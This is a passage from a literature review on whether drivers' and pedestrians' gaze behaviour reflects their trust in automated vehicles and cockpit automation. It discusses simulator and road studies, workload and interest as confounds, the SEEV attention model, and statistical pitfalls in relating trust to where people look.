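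Takeover time followed trust less closely. Petersen and colleagues expected more trusting drivers to wait longer, but those who heard only the warning took over soonest, despite having nearly the highest trust score. Drivers who also heard advice seem to have waited for it. The voice told them to take control about nine seconds after the stopped vehicle appeared, and on average they did so about a second later. This lends some support to Hergeth and colleagues' conclusion that gaze measures trust more directly than other behaviour does.

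But the messages also gave drivers less reason to look. Without them, drivers who never looked up would learn of a stopped vehicle only when the car braked, which lost them 25 points. With them, drivers could rely on the voice to learn of stopped vehicles. Drivers may therefore have looked less partly because they trusted the car and partly because the messages gave them the same information as a glance. Researchers could separate the two effects by raising trust in a way that gives drivers no information about the road, such as through a longer history of faultless driving.

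Heart rate and heart rate variability did not differ significantly between the three drives. So bodily signs of stress don't always accompany changes in trust and gaze, although skin conductance did accompany them in the experiment by Walker and colleagues.

### Before and after take-overs

Gold, Körber and colleagues (2015), in *Trust in Automation – Before and After the Experience of Take-over Scenarios*, found that drivers' trust in automation rose after they had to take back control from a car that had reached its limits. The 72 participants travelled along a simulated three-lane motorway at 120 kilometres an hour in a Level 3 car, had to take over three times, and filled in a questionnaire before and after the drive. However, they expected a smaller safety gain from automation than they had at the start.

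Manchon and colleagues point out that several other studies have found no loss of trust after takeover requests, perhaps because drivers see them as a normal part of how the car works. Another study found that trust fell after repeated requests. A smooth takeover may even reassure drivers that the car can detect its limits, so researchers shouldn't assume that a takeover has lowered trust unless drivers' trust ratings show a drop.

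Gold and colleagues also recorded horizontal gaze behaviour, or how the eyes moved from side to side, to see whether scanning changed with trust. Gaze behaviour changed in the expected direction, in line with the ratings, but the results did not confirm it as a measure of trust.

Side-to-side eye movement is very different from monitoring as other researchers define it. Drivers' eyes move sideways when they look from the road to a mirror, where they may be checking the car, but also when they look from the road to a phone on the passenger seat, where they may be ignoring it.

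Age may have added to the noise. The participants were aged 19 to 79, with a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 22. Ages spread evenly over that range would have a standard deviation of about 17, so the sample must have been mostly younger and older people, with few in between. The older participants rated the automation more positively. If they also moved their eyes differently, age could have hidden a relation between trust and gaze across drivers, or made one appear where none existed. It would have less effect on changes within each driver.

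### When the tablet belongs to the car

In *Investigating Shifts in Driver Attention and Trust Across Manual and Autonomous Driving*, Cai, Demir and colleagues (2025) report that 34 people in a simulated Level 3 car looked at the in-vehicle displays longer and more often if they trusted the car more. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, by the same four people in 2026, almost certainly describes the same experiment. It has the same number of participants, the same four driving modes, the same three gaze measures and the same types of statistical model, so a review should count the two as one study.

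The 2026 paper shows why the result is hard to interpret. The drivers had no side task, and the tablet was the car's own display. It showed the speed limit, upcoming roadworks or traffic jams, whether automated driving was available, and how well the car could perceive its surroundings. Cai and colleagues nevertheless predicted that trust would draw attention to the tablet as it does to a side task, and they interpreted longer looks at it as support.

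If drivers looked at the tablet to check the car, the same result contradicts the usual expectation, because the drivers who trusted the car more checked it more. Some of them may have found the display useful or interesting, and others may have had nothing else to do. Without a side task, drivers give up very little by looking at the car's display, so their looking at it is weak evidence of how much checking they consider necessary.

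The shape of the relation between trust and gaze adds to the doubt. Cai and colleagues measured trust with a single question at the end and allowed the relation to be curved. During automated driving, the linear part of the relation between trust and time spent on the tablet was almost zero, but the curved part was significant. According to their equation, a driver one standard deviation above average trust scores 0.20 higher on the tablet measure than an average driver, and a driver one standard deviation below scores 0.16 higher. The least trusting drivers would then look at the tablet almost as much as the most trusting ones, which does not fit the researchers' description of looking as increasing with trust.

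Their tables also contain 78 tests of trust, each for a particular gaze measure, area and driving mode. Eight were significant, and about four would be expected by chance if trust had no effect. Seven of the eight concerned the tablet. None concerned the windscreen or the speedometer, so the results don't support the paper's conclusion that more trusting drivers paid less attention to the speedometer. The remaining significant result was that more trusting drivers took longer to first look at the mirror during automated driving. That fits the usual expectation, but one result among so many tests is weak evidence.

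### Pedestrians and automated cars

The relation between trust and looking may also apply to people outside the car. In *Pedestrian Trust in Automated Vehicles*, Jayaraman, Creech and colleagues (2019) had 30 people walk on a treadmill to carry balls across a virtual street with automated traffic. The cars drove defensively, normally or aggressively, at a crossing with or without a traffic light. Each participant experienced all six combinations and rated their trust after each one.

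People who trusted the cars more spent less time looking at approaching cars while crossing. The correlation was significant with normal driving (−0.34) and aggressive driving (−0.25), but not with defensive driving (−0.23). The correlations were weaker while people waited at the kerb and close to zero while they were busy with the balls. Time spent looking at traffic seems to reflect trust most closely when a mistake would put the person in danger.

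The traffic light may explain part of the relation. For each driving style, people gave one rating at a crossing with a light and one at a crossing without. The light raised trust, but it also showed people when the cars had to stop, so people had less need to watch the cars.

People trusted the cars less when the driving seemed more aggressive. However, they spent 25 per cent of their time looking at approaching cars that drove defensively and 13 per cent looking at those that drove aggressively. Defensive cars slowed down from 50 metres away and so stayed in view for longer. A researcher relying on gaze alone would have wrongly concluded that people trusted the defensive cars least.

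### Why about half the articles found no relation

The record in Lee and Gutzwiller's review may be mixed because researchers measure monitoring in different ways, and no single measure has been related to trust in every study. Hergeth and colleagues found that trust was related to how often drivers looked, while Manchon and colleagues found that it was related to how long they looked but not how often. Zhang and colleagues found a relation with looks at the side task but not, over the whole drive, with looks at the road. Whether a reviewer counts their study as a success therefore depends on whether the reviewer accepts looks at the side task as a measure of monitoring.

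Some of these contradictions may be due to sampling error. In Petersen and colleagues' study, glance frequency and average glance length fell by about the same proportion, but only the measure that combined them reached significance. Testing more drivers would not resolve other differences between measures. For example, side-to-side eye movement does not distinguish looks at the road from looks at a phone.

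Small samples can explain many of the failures, but they are a less convincing explanation for the result of Gold and colleagues' study, which was the largest of these, with 72 participants. It also compared the same people before and after a drive, which removes many of the differences between drivers. The choice of gaze measure probably explains that study's result better.

A third possible reason is that some researchers can't tell from a driver's gaze whether the driver is checking on the car. In the study by Cai and colleagues, the tablet that counted as a distraction was the car's own display. Zhang and colleagues put the video on the steering wheel, directly below the road, where drivers could probably follow some of the traffic without looking up. Petersen and colleagues placed the side task well to the right and projected the car's speed and mode onto the road scene, so a look at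 the status display counted as a look at the road. They couldn't tell which of the two a driver was checking, but they could distinguish both from the side task.

Experiments with a demanding side task that drew drivers' eyes away from the road have generally found the expected relation on at least one measure. This fits the argument that drivers reveal their trust when looking up interrupts something else they need to do. However, there are only a few such experiments, and they also differ from the others in ways that make a relation easier to detect. Manchon and colleagues selected drivers with extreme trust scores, and Wang compared a car that drove perfectly with one that drove badly. In contrast, Cai and colleagues had all their drivers use the same car and did not select them for their trust.

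To find out which explanation matters most, researchers would have to vary one feature at a time. For example, they could show half the drivers a film on the steering wheel and the other half the same film low in the centre of the car, then compare how closely trust and gaze are related in the two groups. Such a comparison needs far more drivers than detecting the relation itself. If the correlation were −0.2 with one position and −0.4 with the other, a study would need about 330 drivers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

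### Why counting significant results is not enough

If about half of the studies find a significant correlation between trust and gaze, that count alone doesn't show how strong the correlation is or whether it varies between studies. A true correlation of −0.5 would be significant in about half of studies with 16 drivers each. The same is true of a correlation of −0.3 with 43 drivers per study, or −0.2 with 97. The count could also be about half if the correlation were −0.6 in half the studies, perhaps those with an absorbing side task, and zero in the rest.

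The count also doesn't show that trust and gaze are unrelated. If they were, only about one study in 40 would find a significant negative correlation by chance, so 22 articles would probably include at most one such result, but Lee and Gutzwiller found about eleven.

Selective reporting could account for some of the negative correlations between gaze and trust. If no relation exists, a study that tests 20 independent gaze measures has a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one significant negative correlation. If 22 such studies each reported their best result, about nine would report a significant negative correlation. Real gaze measures overlap, which lowers the chance.

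The results are more consistent in effect size than in statistical significance. The table expresses some of them as correlations. For Manchon and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues, each correlation is the square root of the share of variation that trust group accounted for, with the sign added. The correlations for Jayaraman and colleagues come directly from their paper.

| Study | Trust and time spent looking at ... | Correlation | Significant |
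|---|---|---|---|
| Manchon and colleagues | the driving environment | −0.34 | yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | the road ahead | −0.24 | no |
| Zhang and colleagues | the video | +0.34 | yes |
| Jayaraman and colleagues | normal cars, while crossing | −0.34 | yes |
| Jayaraman and colleagues | aggressive cars, while crossing | −0.25 | yes |
| Jayaraman and colleagues | defensive cars, while crossing | −0.23 | no |
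| Jayaraman and colleagues | normal cars, while waiting | −0.24 | no |
| Jayaraman and colleagues | aggressive cars, while waiting | −0.13 | no |
| Jayaraman and colleagues | defensive cars, while waiting | −0.07 | no |

Every relationship has the expected sign. The one for the video was expected to be positive because more trusting drivers should watch more of it. The correlations of −0.24 and −0.25 in the pedestrian study are nearly identical, but in a tally of results one would be counted as a failure and the other as a success.

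From these figures, it seems reasonable to expect a correlation of −0.2 to −0.35 between trust and time spent looking at the road or at approaching cars when looking matters. The figures come from few people, and the use of extreme groups in Manchon and colleagues' study probably exaggerates its correlation. Walker and colleagues describe the relation in their experiment as strong, so some designs may produce a larger correlation. Averaging the rows would be a mistake, because the pedestrian study includes repeated ratings from the same people, while the two driving studies compare different people.

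A meta-analysis does this averaging properly, by giving more weight to larger studies and including results whether or not they were significant. Suppose two studies with 35 drivers each find a correlation of −0.30. Neither result is significant on its own (p = 0.08), so a count of significant results would treat both studies as failures. The combined correlation is also −0.30, but it is significant, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.06 to −0.50.

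A useful meta-analysis would separate differences between drivers from changes within a driver, and looks at the road from looks at the car's displays. It would also count each experiment only once, even if several papers describe it. For this to be possible, researchers must publish the size and precision of every result, including the disappointing ones. Petersen and colleagues did so for monitoring frequency, which fell by 18 per cent.

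## Separating trust from workload, interest and the demands of the road

Trust and looking at the road can be correlated even if neither affects the other. For example, heavy traffic gives drivers more to watch and may also make them trust the car less. Other factors can hide a real relation. A driver who distrusts the car may still keep looking at a tablet because the film on it is gripping.

### Four reasons to look somewhere

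Christopher Wickens, an engineering psychologist, and his colleagues developed the SEEV model to predict where people look when several things compete for their eyes. The name comes from its four terms, which Wickens, Gutzwiller and Santamaria (2015), in *Discrete task switching in overload*, define. Salience (S) is how much an area stands out. Effort (F) is the work of moving the eyes there from where they are now. Expectancy (X) is how likely the person thinks it is that the area will offer something new. Value (V) is the importance of a task multiplied by the area's relevance to it. A common version of the model adds up the terms to give the attractiveness of area i:

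A<sub>i</sub> = sS<sub>i</sub> − fF<sub>i</sub> + xX<sub>i</sub> + vV<sub>i</sub>

The small letters are weights. Each area then receives a share of gaze in proportion to its attractiveness, A<sub>i</sub> / Σ<sub>j</sub> A<sub>j</sub>.

Salience and effort don't depend on trust. The brightness of the brake lights and the distance between the tablet and the windscreen are the same for trusting and wary drivers. Trust can lower the road's expectancy, because a trusting driver expects fewer failures, and its value, because events on the road matter less to someone who thinks the car will deal with them. But expectancy also depends on the traffic, and value also depends on what the driver stands to lose.

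Suppose the road has a weighted attractiveness of 4 for Ines and her film has 6, so she spends 40 per cent of her time looking at the road. Any one of the changes in the table reduces that share to 33 per cent.

| Change | Term affected | Road | Film | Share of gaze on the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 4 | 6 | 40% |
| Ines comes to trust the car more | expectancy of the road, −1 | 3 | 6 | 33% |
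| The traffic thins out | expectancy of the road, −1 | 3 | 6 | 33% |
| The researcher drops a bonus for safe driving | value of the road, −1 | 3 | 6 | 33% |
| Dusk makes other cars stand out less | salience of the road, −1 | 3 | 6 | 33% |
| The film gets more exciting | value of the film, +2 | 4 | 8 | 33% |

An eye tracker would record the same fall in every case.

Wickens, Sebok and colleagues report that the model predicted how pilots divided their attention across an automated Boeing 747 cockpit with a correlation of 0.85. The model had no separate term for trust, which suggests that tasks and layout determine much of where people look. Trust could still explain differences between people. For example, two pilots may both look most at the same display, but the one who distrusts the autopilot may look at it more than the other does.

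### When a harder task lowers both trust and looking

Workload is the best-studied alternative to trust as an explanation for where people look. In 2018, Karpinsky and colleagues had students use the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a NASA program that simulates cockpit tasks. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting circle inside a square. They also watched engine gauges with the help of a warning light that was right 70 per cent of the time. When the circle was harder to control, they looked at the gauges less and reported less trust in the light, although it was just as reliable.

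In most of the driving studies, people who trusted the automation less looked at the road more. In this study, the harder tracking task reduced both the students' trust in the light and their monitoring. A researcher who had recorded only gaze would have wrongly concluded that the harder task increased their trust.

There are two possible explanations for this. The students may have come to distrust the light and therefore looked less at its part of the screen. A mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one variable's effect passes through another, supported this explanation in the first of Karpinsky's two experiments but not in the second. Alternatively, the students may have trusted the light less because they looked at it less. Sato, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Task priority reduces an adverse effect of task load on automation trust*, suggest that busy people see less of what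 the light does and so underrate it. Mediation analysis can't show whether trust or gaze changed first, because the researchers controlled only the tracking task and recorded the other two.

Sato, Chancey and Yamani (2025), in *Automation to autonomy*, found the usual pattern with a similar warning system. As people used it repeatedly, they trusted it more and paid less attention to it, though practice or boredom may partly explain the drop in attention. Whether trust and monitoring rise and fall together may therefore depend on why trust changes. Experience of a system can raise trust and make checking seem less necessary, whereas a competing task can reduce both trust and monitoring.

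### Raising the stakes and changing priorities

Karpinsky's students lost nothing if they missed a failure. In *Automation trust increases under high-workload multitasking scenarios involving risk*, Sato, Yamani and colleagues (2019) therefore told half of their 40 participants that they would have to repeat the experiment if they performed poorly. In the 2022 experiment, Sato and colleagues instead varied the importance of the tracking task by giving each participant a target based on their practice results. One group had to track better than in practice, and the other was allowed to track worse. Everyone also had to keep two fuel tanks filled.

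Both experiments used a questionnaire that separates performance-based trust, which is trust in what a system does, from trust based on how it works and why its designers built it. The table shows average performance-based trust in the warning light on a scale from 5 to 60.

| Group | Easy tracking | Hard tracking |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 46.3 | 42.8 |
| Threat of repeating the experiment | 45.2 | 48.5 |
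| Tracking not a priority | 45.5 | 40.4 |
| Tracking a priority | 42.8 | 42.8 |

Harder tracking was associated with lower trust when there was no threat and with higher trust when there was one. The data were 4.6 times as likely under a model in which the threat changed the effect of tracking difficulty as under one in which it didn't, but the evidence for an effect was not convincing in either group alone. The later article misdescribes this result by saying that workload lowers trust only when people perceive high risk, the reverse of what the ratings show.

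The threat experiment is also a doubtful test of workload. On a scale from 6 to 126, participants rated their workload at 49.8 with easy tracking and 51.7 with hard tracking, so they barely noticed the difference. The trust ratings suggest a pattern, but the most common gaze measure, the share of time spent looking at the gauges, didn't differ substantially between any of the conditions.

Changing the priority of the tracking task had a clearer effect on gaze than making the task harder. Participants looked at the gauges for 14 per cent of the time when tracking was not a priority and 10 per cent when it was, while harder tracking lowered the share from 13 to 11 per cent. In SEEV terms, the instructions changed the value of looking at the gauges, but average performance-based trust hardly differed between the two priority groups, at 43.0 and 42.8.

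The group told to concentrate on tracking saw less of the warning light but trusted it about as much as the other group did, which counts against the idea that people trust a light less because they see less of it. With only 17 people in each group, however, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. Sato and colleagues had expected harder tracking to lower trust mainly in the group that gave priority to tracking, but they found the opposite. None of the effects was clear on the Jian scale.

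Looking at the gauges also didn't always mean checking the automation. The warning lights were directly above the gauges, and the analysis counted both as one area of interest. Participants had to respond to 40 alarms in each 20-minute block by clicking on the lights and, if the alarm was genuine, on a gauge. If each response took two seconds of looking, the alarms would account for 80 seconds, or 7 per cent of the block. Participants could then have spent more than half of the recorded looking time responding to alarms. Researchers interested in trust should analyse the gauges separately and count only looks that begin while no alarm is active.

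Sato's (2020) master's thesis, *Exploring the Effects of Task Priority on Attention Allocation and Trust*, is an earlier account of the same priority experiment.

### Entropy rises with trust and falls with workload

Task difficulty can also change gaze entropy, a measure of how widely and unpredictably the eyes move between areas, so a change in entropy may not reflect trust. Cui and colleagues calculated it for 39 people who did the tracking task, watched the gauges with the help of a warning light that was right 70 per cent of the time, and followed spoken instructions to change radio frequencies. Harder tracking reduced stationary entropy from 0.72 to 0.58 and transition entropy from 0.23 to 0.19. Participants looked at the tracking task more and moved their eyes more predictably.

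More radio messages had the opposite effect. People who received 16 per block had higher entropy on both measures than people who received four. Cui and colleagues had expected both kinds of extra work to lower entropy. They suggest that the messages made people switch between tasks, while tracking kept their gaze in one place. Researchers therefore can't use a single workload score to correct entropy, because the same score can go with high or low entropy.

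Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze transition entropy and automation trust in a multitasking workspace*, then compared entropy with trust. They probably used the same recordings, since the two analyses share four authors and both draw on an experiment by Sato and colleagues with this task battery. People who reported more performance-based trust moved their eyes less predictably, but entropy was not clearly related to the other two kinds of trust.

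Workload alone could produce this correlation. If harder tracking lowers both entropy and trust, as it did in Karpinsky's experiments, the two will rise and fall together even if neither influences the other. The radio messages raised entropy, but the original experiment found that the number of interruptions did not affect trust. Software that treated higher entropy as a sign of higher trust would therefore have wrongly reported that people who received 16 messages trusted the warning light more.

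A fairer test would calculate the correlation separately for the easy and hard tracking blocks. If the correlation disappeared, the difference in workload between the blocks probably caused it. If it remained, workload could still be the cause, because some people find the same task harder than others do, so the analysis would also need each person's workload rating.

### A film that holds the eyes

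Interest can change where drivers look even when the car, the traffic and their trust stay the same. Wickens and colleagues later developed a model that predicts when overloaded people switch tasks. In it, they split SEEV's value term into priority and interest because an engaging task can hold attention whatever its importance. They cite evidence that drivers sometimes attend to a phone conversation instead of the more important task of driving safely.

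An analysis of 31 experiments found that when people could either continue a task or switch to another, they continued about 60 per cent of the time. When they could choose between an easier and a harder task, they chose the easier one 63 per cent of the time. There were too few studies of interest to estimate its influence in the same way. In one of them, people preferred search databases they found interesting to ones they found easy.

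Small differences in interest can have large effects on monitoring. Suppose a driver decides once a second whether to go on watching a film, and looks at the road for one second whenever they look up. If the chance that they continue watching is 90 per cent, an average look at the film lasts 10 seconds, and they check the road about 5.5 times a minute. If a better film raises that chance to 95 per cent, an average look lasts 20 seconds, and they check the road about 2.9 times a minute. The monitoring ratio falls from 9 to 5 per cent. A researcher who applied the formula λqL / c and ignored the film would conclude that the driver now expected failures about half as often.

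How often drivers look at a screen depends on what it shows. In *Effects of automation trust in drivers’ visual distraction during automation*, drivers looked at variety shows more often than at news. If drivers choose what to watch, interest and trust may also become linked, since those who trust the car may pick a thriller while those who don't may pick something they can easily interrupt. Part of the relation between trust and gaze would then be due to what drivers chose to watch.

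### What bends do to the eyes

The road affects where drivers look, even when the car does the steering. Someone steering through a bend mostly looks at the part of the road they will reach in one to three seconds, and occasionally glances further ahead, towards the end of the bend. Researchers call the near looks guiding fixations and the far ones look-ahead fixations.

In *Looking at the Road When Driving Around Bends*, Schnebelen, Lappi and colleagues (2019) compared where 18 people looked when they steered a simulated car and when the car steered itself. The road had no traffic, and the drivers took the same six bends at 60, 75 and 90 kilometres an hour. When the car steered itself, the share of look-ahead fixations rose from 8.4 to 17.7 per cent on the approach to a bend and from 4.5 to 32.3 per cent in the bend. Drivers also switched between looking near and far more often at higher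 speeds, especially when the car was steering itself on the approach to a bend.

These differences are large enough to distort a study that divides the windscreen into near and far road. If straight stretches resemble the approaches in this experiment, look-ahead fixations would make up about 21 per cent of a driver's fixations when a self-driving car spends a fifth of its journey in bends, and about 26 per cent when it spends three-fifths. An analyst who took far looks as checks for trouble would wrongly conclude that drivers trusted the car less on the winding route.

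In earlier comparisons of manual and automated driving, the automated car followed a different path from the one the driver steered, so the view differed too. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2021), in *Drivers use active gaze to monitor waypoints during automated driving*, controlled for this by recording each person's steering and later replaying it as automated driving. People looked 2.0 seconds ahead on average when steering and 2.17 seconds ahead during the replay, a difference of less than 1.5 metres at the car's speed of eight metres a second.

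With automation on, drivers also largely kept the gaze pattern of manual driving, although they no longer needed it to steer. Their eyes jumped to a point on the road ahead, followed it as it came closer, and then jumped to a new one. Some of this may be an automatic response to the moving scene, which even people watching a video of a journey might show.

A look at the road therefore isn't always a check on the car. Kohn and colleagues point out that looks at an area are informative only when trust in the automation is relevant there. Drivers with no film to watch will probably look along a bend as they pass through it, whether or not they trust the steering. This was the situation of Mole's participants, because the simulator showed little but a road across grass and the experimenters had told them to be ready to take over. It is unclear how far drivers with a film to watch would keep the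 same pattern.

Mole and colleagues suggest using the similarity to monitor drivers. Software could compare a driver's gaze with how people look at a given bend when they steer, and treat a large difference as a sign that the driver isn't supervising closely. This accounts for the shape of the road, which a simple count of glances does not.

### Subtracting workload, and when that goes wrong

Researchers often try to remove a rival cause with statistics. Suppose a study measures trust, rated workload and the share of time drivers spend looking at the road, in traffic that is heavier for some drivers than for others. Trust (T) and gaze (G) correlate at −0.40, trust and load (L) at −0.50, and gaze and load at +0.50. The partial correlation estimates how closely trust and gaze would be related among drivers with the same load:

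(r<sub>TG</sub> − r<sub>TL</sub>r<sub>GL</sub>) / √((1 − r<sub>TL</sub>²)(1 − r<sub>GL</sub>²))

= (−0.40 − (−0.50 × 0.50)) / √(0.75 × 0.75)

= −0.15 / 0.75 = −0.20

If load were the only thing connecting trust and gaze, their correlation would be −0.25, the product of −0.50 and 0.50. Subtracting this leaves −0.15, and the division adjusts for the variation that load explains. If heavy traffic makes drivers feel busy, watch the road and distrust the car, then −0.20 is the better estimate of how trust and gaze are related.

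But distrust may also increase workload. A driver who doubts the car may try to follow a film and the road at once, which is tiring. In this case, the effort of supervising is part of how distrust affects gaze. A regression based on the same three correlations gives trust a direct effect of −0.20 on gaze and an indirect effect, through load, of −0.50 × 0.40, which is also −0.20. The total effect is −0.40, so holding load constant leaves out half of it. We cannot tell from the three correlations which account is correct.

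Correcting for load can even create a relation between trust and gaze where none exists. This can happen if distrust and looking at the road both make a drive feel more demanding. If each correlates with load as strongly as before, the formula gives a correlation of 0.25 / 0.75, or +0.33, between trust and looking at the road. Among drivers who report the same load, those who look at the road a lot owe more of their rating to looking and less to distrust, so they appear to trust the car more.

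Measuring workload poorly causes the opposite problem, because the correction then removes too little. Suppose workload is a common cause of trust and gaze, but the workload rating has a reliability of only 0.6. A perfect rating would correlate with trust at about −0.65 instead of −0.50, and with gaze at about +0.65 instead of +0.50. The partial correlation between trust and gaze would then be about +0.03. The −0.20 in the example could therefore be entirely due to workload that the rating missed.

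The estimate is also imprecise. With 40 drivers, a partial correlation of −0.20 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.48 to +0.12. A study would need about 195 drivers to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of that size.

It makes sense to report the correlation with and without the correction, and to say what each assumes about cause and effect. It can help to have drivers rate their workload in a manual drive on the same road, before they have experienced the automation. That rating can't be a result of distrust in how the automation behaves, but it will miss any load that arises only later.

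### Controls that keep the causes apart

A better solution is to vary trust and workload independently. Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, had 96 people monitor displays whose automation was 70, 85 or 95 per cent reliable, under both high and low workload. Every level of reliability was paired with every level of workload, so a difference between reliable and unreliable displays can't be due to a difference in assigned workload.

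The same idea would work in the 30-minute drive with gentle swerves described earlier. The researcher could replace the film with a search task on the tablet and assign half of each group to an easy version and half to a hard one. With 128 drivers, 32 in each combination, the study could detect an average effect of the swerves of half a standard deviation. Testing whether load alters that effect would take about 512 drivers, if the study is to detect a difference of half a standard deviation between the effect under easy search and the effect under hard search.

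The source of the extra work also affects where drivers look. A harder search task keeps their eyes on the tablet, while heavier traffic draws them to the road, although drivers may rate both as equally demanding. Researchers should vary one source and hold the other constant.

Drivers should rate their workload after each condition, because a change meant to make a task more demanding may not feel that way to them. Doubling how often the tracking circle drifted raised rated workload from 66 to 77 in the priority experiment, but made almost no difference in the threat experiment. The usual questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index, has six items, including mental demand, effort and frustration. Ratings should differ between the easy and hard search and, ideally, not between the steady and the swerving car. If the swerves also raise workload, the researcher has to consider whether they did so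 by causing distrust or by making the tablet harder to use.

When the side task is a film, drivers' interest in it also needs to be separated from their trust in the car. Drivers' own ratings after the drive can mislead, because someone who kept looking up to check the car will have missed parts of the film and may rate it as less absorbing for that reason. A separate group with no car to supervise can rate the film while an eye tracker records how often they look away from it. Showing every driver the same film at the same point in the drive keeps its content constant, but their tastes will still differ.

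Researchers should measure gaze while all drivers face the same bends, traffic and speed, which a simulator can match to the second. Earlier and later periods should also match each other, or a change in gaze caused by the start of a winding stretch may look like a change in trust.

Pupil size also reflects mental effort, so it can supplement the workload ratings without interrupting the driver. But light affects it much more. The pupil is about two millimetres across in bright light and up to eight in the dark, while mental effort usually changes it by less than half a millimetre. If the road is brighter than the film, the pupil shrinks whenever the driver looks up, so a wary driver could seem less mentally loaded just because of where they looked. Pupils also appear narrower to a camera when the eyes turn away from it. Researchers should therefore record pupil size only when they can keep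 the cabin lighting constant and match the film's brightness to that of the simulated road, and they should compare only moments when drivers were looking at the same place.

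## Measuring on real roads and in cars that watch the driver's eyes

On public roads, researchers can't give every driver the same bends, traffic and light. The danger is also real, so they can't use much of what makes gaze easy to interpret in a simulator, such as letting the car drift out of its lane to see who notices, or showing a film to a driver who is responsible for watching the road. Road studies have shown that people look away more when the car steers itself, but very few have also measured trust.

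### An hour on Dutch roads

In *On-road trust and perceived risk in Level 2 automation*, Stapel, Gentner and Happee (2022) had thirty people drive a Toyota Corolla on public roads near Delft and Rotterdam for about an hour, partly by hand and partly with a Level 2 system. Every 40 seconds, an experimenter in the back seat asked them how much they trusted the situation and, while the system was on, how much they trusted the automation. Drivers also wore eye-tracking glasses, but the researchers used these only to measure pupil size, not where drivers looked.

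Many of the study's problems would also have affected a study of gaze direction. Ten of the 30 drivers needed their own glasses to drive safely and so could not wear the tracker. The researchers excluded pupil data from tunnels because of the darkness. Eleven drivers got into congestion, and one drove the route in the opposite direction to avoid a severe jam. Drivers who had never used such a system happened to meet about six more merging vehicles an hour than drivers who had. If they had also looked around more, an analyst could easily have attributed this to their inexperience with the system rather than to the traffic.

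Safety concerns also prevented fully random assignment. The researchers randomised whether people drove by hand or with automation first, but let two inexperienced drivers start by hand because they became anxious while joining the motorway. Anxious drivers may well be among the least trusting, so even two exceptions could affect a small comparison.

Drivers also wore a pressure sensor on one thumb and were asked to press it whenever they felt at risk. The team had used the device successfully in a simulator. On the road, 15 drivers sometimes forgot to press it, 15 sometimes pressed late, and only eight reported no difficulty. Supervising a real car seems to have left them too little attention for a second task, so a rating method should be tested on the road even if it has worked in the laboratory.

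The spoken ratings worked better. With the system on, trust in the situation averaged 84 per cent of the scale and trust in the automation 75 per cent. Drivers trusted the situation slightly less on a busy motorway than on a quiet one, but their trust in the automation did not differ significantly between roads. A driver asked only "How much do you trust this?" may therefore answer about the traffic, or about their own ability to cope with it.

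Stapel and colleagues also filmed the pedals and found that people who trusted the automation more tended to keep their feet away from them for longer. But there was almost no correlation between the two within individual drivers as their trust changed (−0.02, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.30 to 0.26). Foot position may therefore help to distinguish trusting drivers from wary ones, but reveal little about changes in a driver's trust. The same could be true of gaze on real roads.

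Pupil size was not very useful. On average, pupils widened when drivers braked hard or when the car steered them back into their lane, but not when drivers reported feeling at risk. A program trained on pupil size, heart rate and skin conductance recognised 59 per cent of the risky moments and 64 per cent of the uneventful ones, which is only slightly better than guessing.

### A real car on an empty track

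Morales-Alvarez, Marouf and colleagues (2021), in *Real-World Evaluation of the Impact of Automated Driving System Technology*, recorded both trust and gaze direction in a real car, though not in traffic. Fourteen people sat behind the wheel of a Toyota on a straight test track while an open-source system drove it at 30 or 50 kilometres an hour. After 30 seconds, a sound signalled them to take over. A supervisor in the passenger seat was ready to step in.

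In some runs, the participants had nothing else to do. In others, they felt for screws in a bag of chocolate balls, typed a text backwards on a phone, or named the colour of the letters in words such as "red" shown on the phone. At the end of the session, they rated their trust in each condition from 0 to 5.

| Task | Looks from task to road per minute (30 / 50 km/h) | Average look at the road (30 / 50 km/h) | Trust (30 / 50 km/h) |
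|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 15.6 s / 15.8 s | 4.2 / 4.2 |
| Screws in a bag | 3 / 3 | 12.5 s / 11.7 s | 3.8 / 3.5 |
| Naming colours | 15 / 20 | 0.9 s / 1.1 s | 3.4 / 3.0 |
| Typing backwards | 12 / 14 | 0.7 s / 0.9 s | 2.9 / 2.7 |

At 50 kilometres an hour, participants doing either phone task looked up more often and for longer than at 30. While they were naming colours, the share of time they spent looking at the road roughly doubled. Trust did not differ significantly between the speeds. A crash does more harm at the higher speed, so drivers have more reason to look at the road even if they don't expect failures to be more likely.

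Across the four tasks, participants trusted the car more when they looked at the road for longer at a time, the opposite of what is usually expected. Both trust and the length of their looks were highest when they had nothing to do and lowest while they were typing. Typing kept their eyes on the phone, and it may also have made them feel less able to step in.

Morales-Alvarez and colleagues did not test whether participants who trusted the car more looked at the road less, and 14 participants would have been too few to reliably detect a correlation weaker than about 0.7. The runs were also too short for trust to develop, and participants could learn when to look up because the sound always came after 30 seconds.

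### More looks away, with no trust ratings

The best evidence that partial automation changes where drivers look is a meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025). It combined 41 studies that compared manual driving with Level 2 driving, 19 of them on real roads. Across the 17 samples with gaze data, drivers looked less at the road and more elsewhere when the automation was on, by about half a standard deviation (0.51, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.29 to 0.73).

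The analysis did not include trust as an outcome, and its result can be explained without it. A driver who is no longer steering has less reason to look where the car is going. Vasta and Biondi suggest that supervising is dull and drivers look around to keep themselves at a comfortable level of activity. The analysis also counted the instrument panel as irrelevant to driving, and looks at it increased more (0.66) than looks at other off-road areas (0.40). Some of those drivers may have been monitoring the system rather than neglecting their task.

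In the meta-analysis's three simulator samples, drivers did much more of other activities, such as texting, when the automation was on (0.76), but in its seven road samples the increase was small and not significant (0.11). Real danger may have restrained drivers on the road, although three simulator samples are very few. For gaze, the difference between road and simulator was not significant (p = 0.13), but only six of the samples came from roads, so a sizeable difference could have gone undetected.

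Longer road trials show how behaviour changes as drivers get used to a system. In *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) report on 29 people in the Boston area who used a Volvo with a Level 2 system for four weeks. The drivers took part in three groups because Volvo dealers updated the cars' software twice during the trial. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) had already described the same trial in *Rinse and repeat*.

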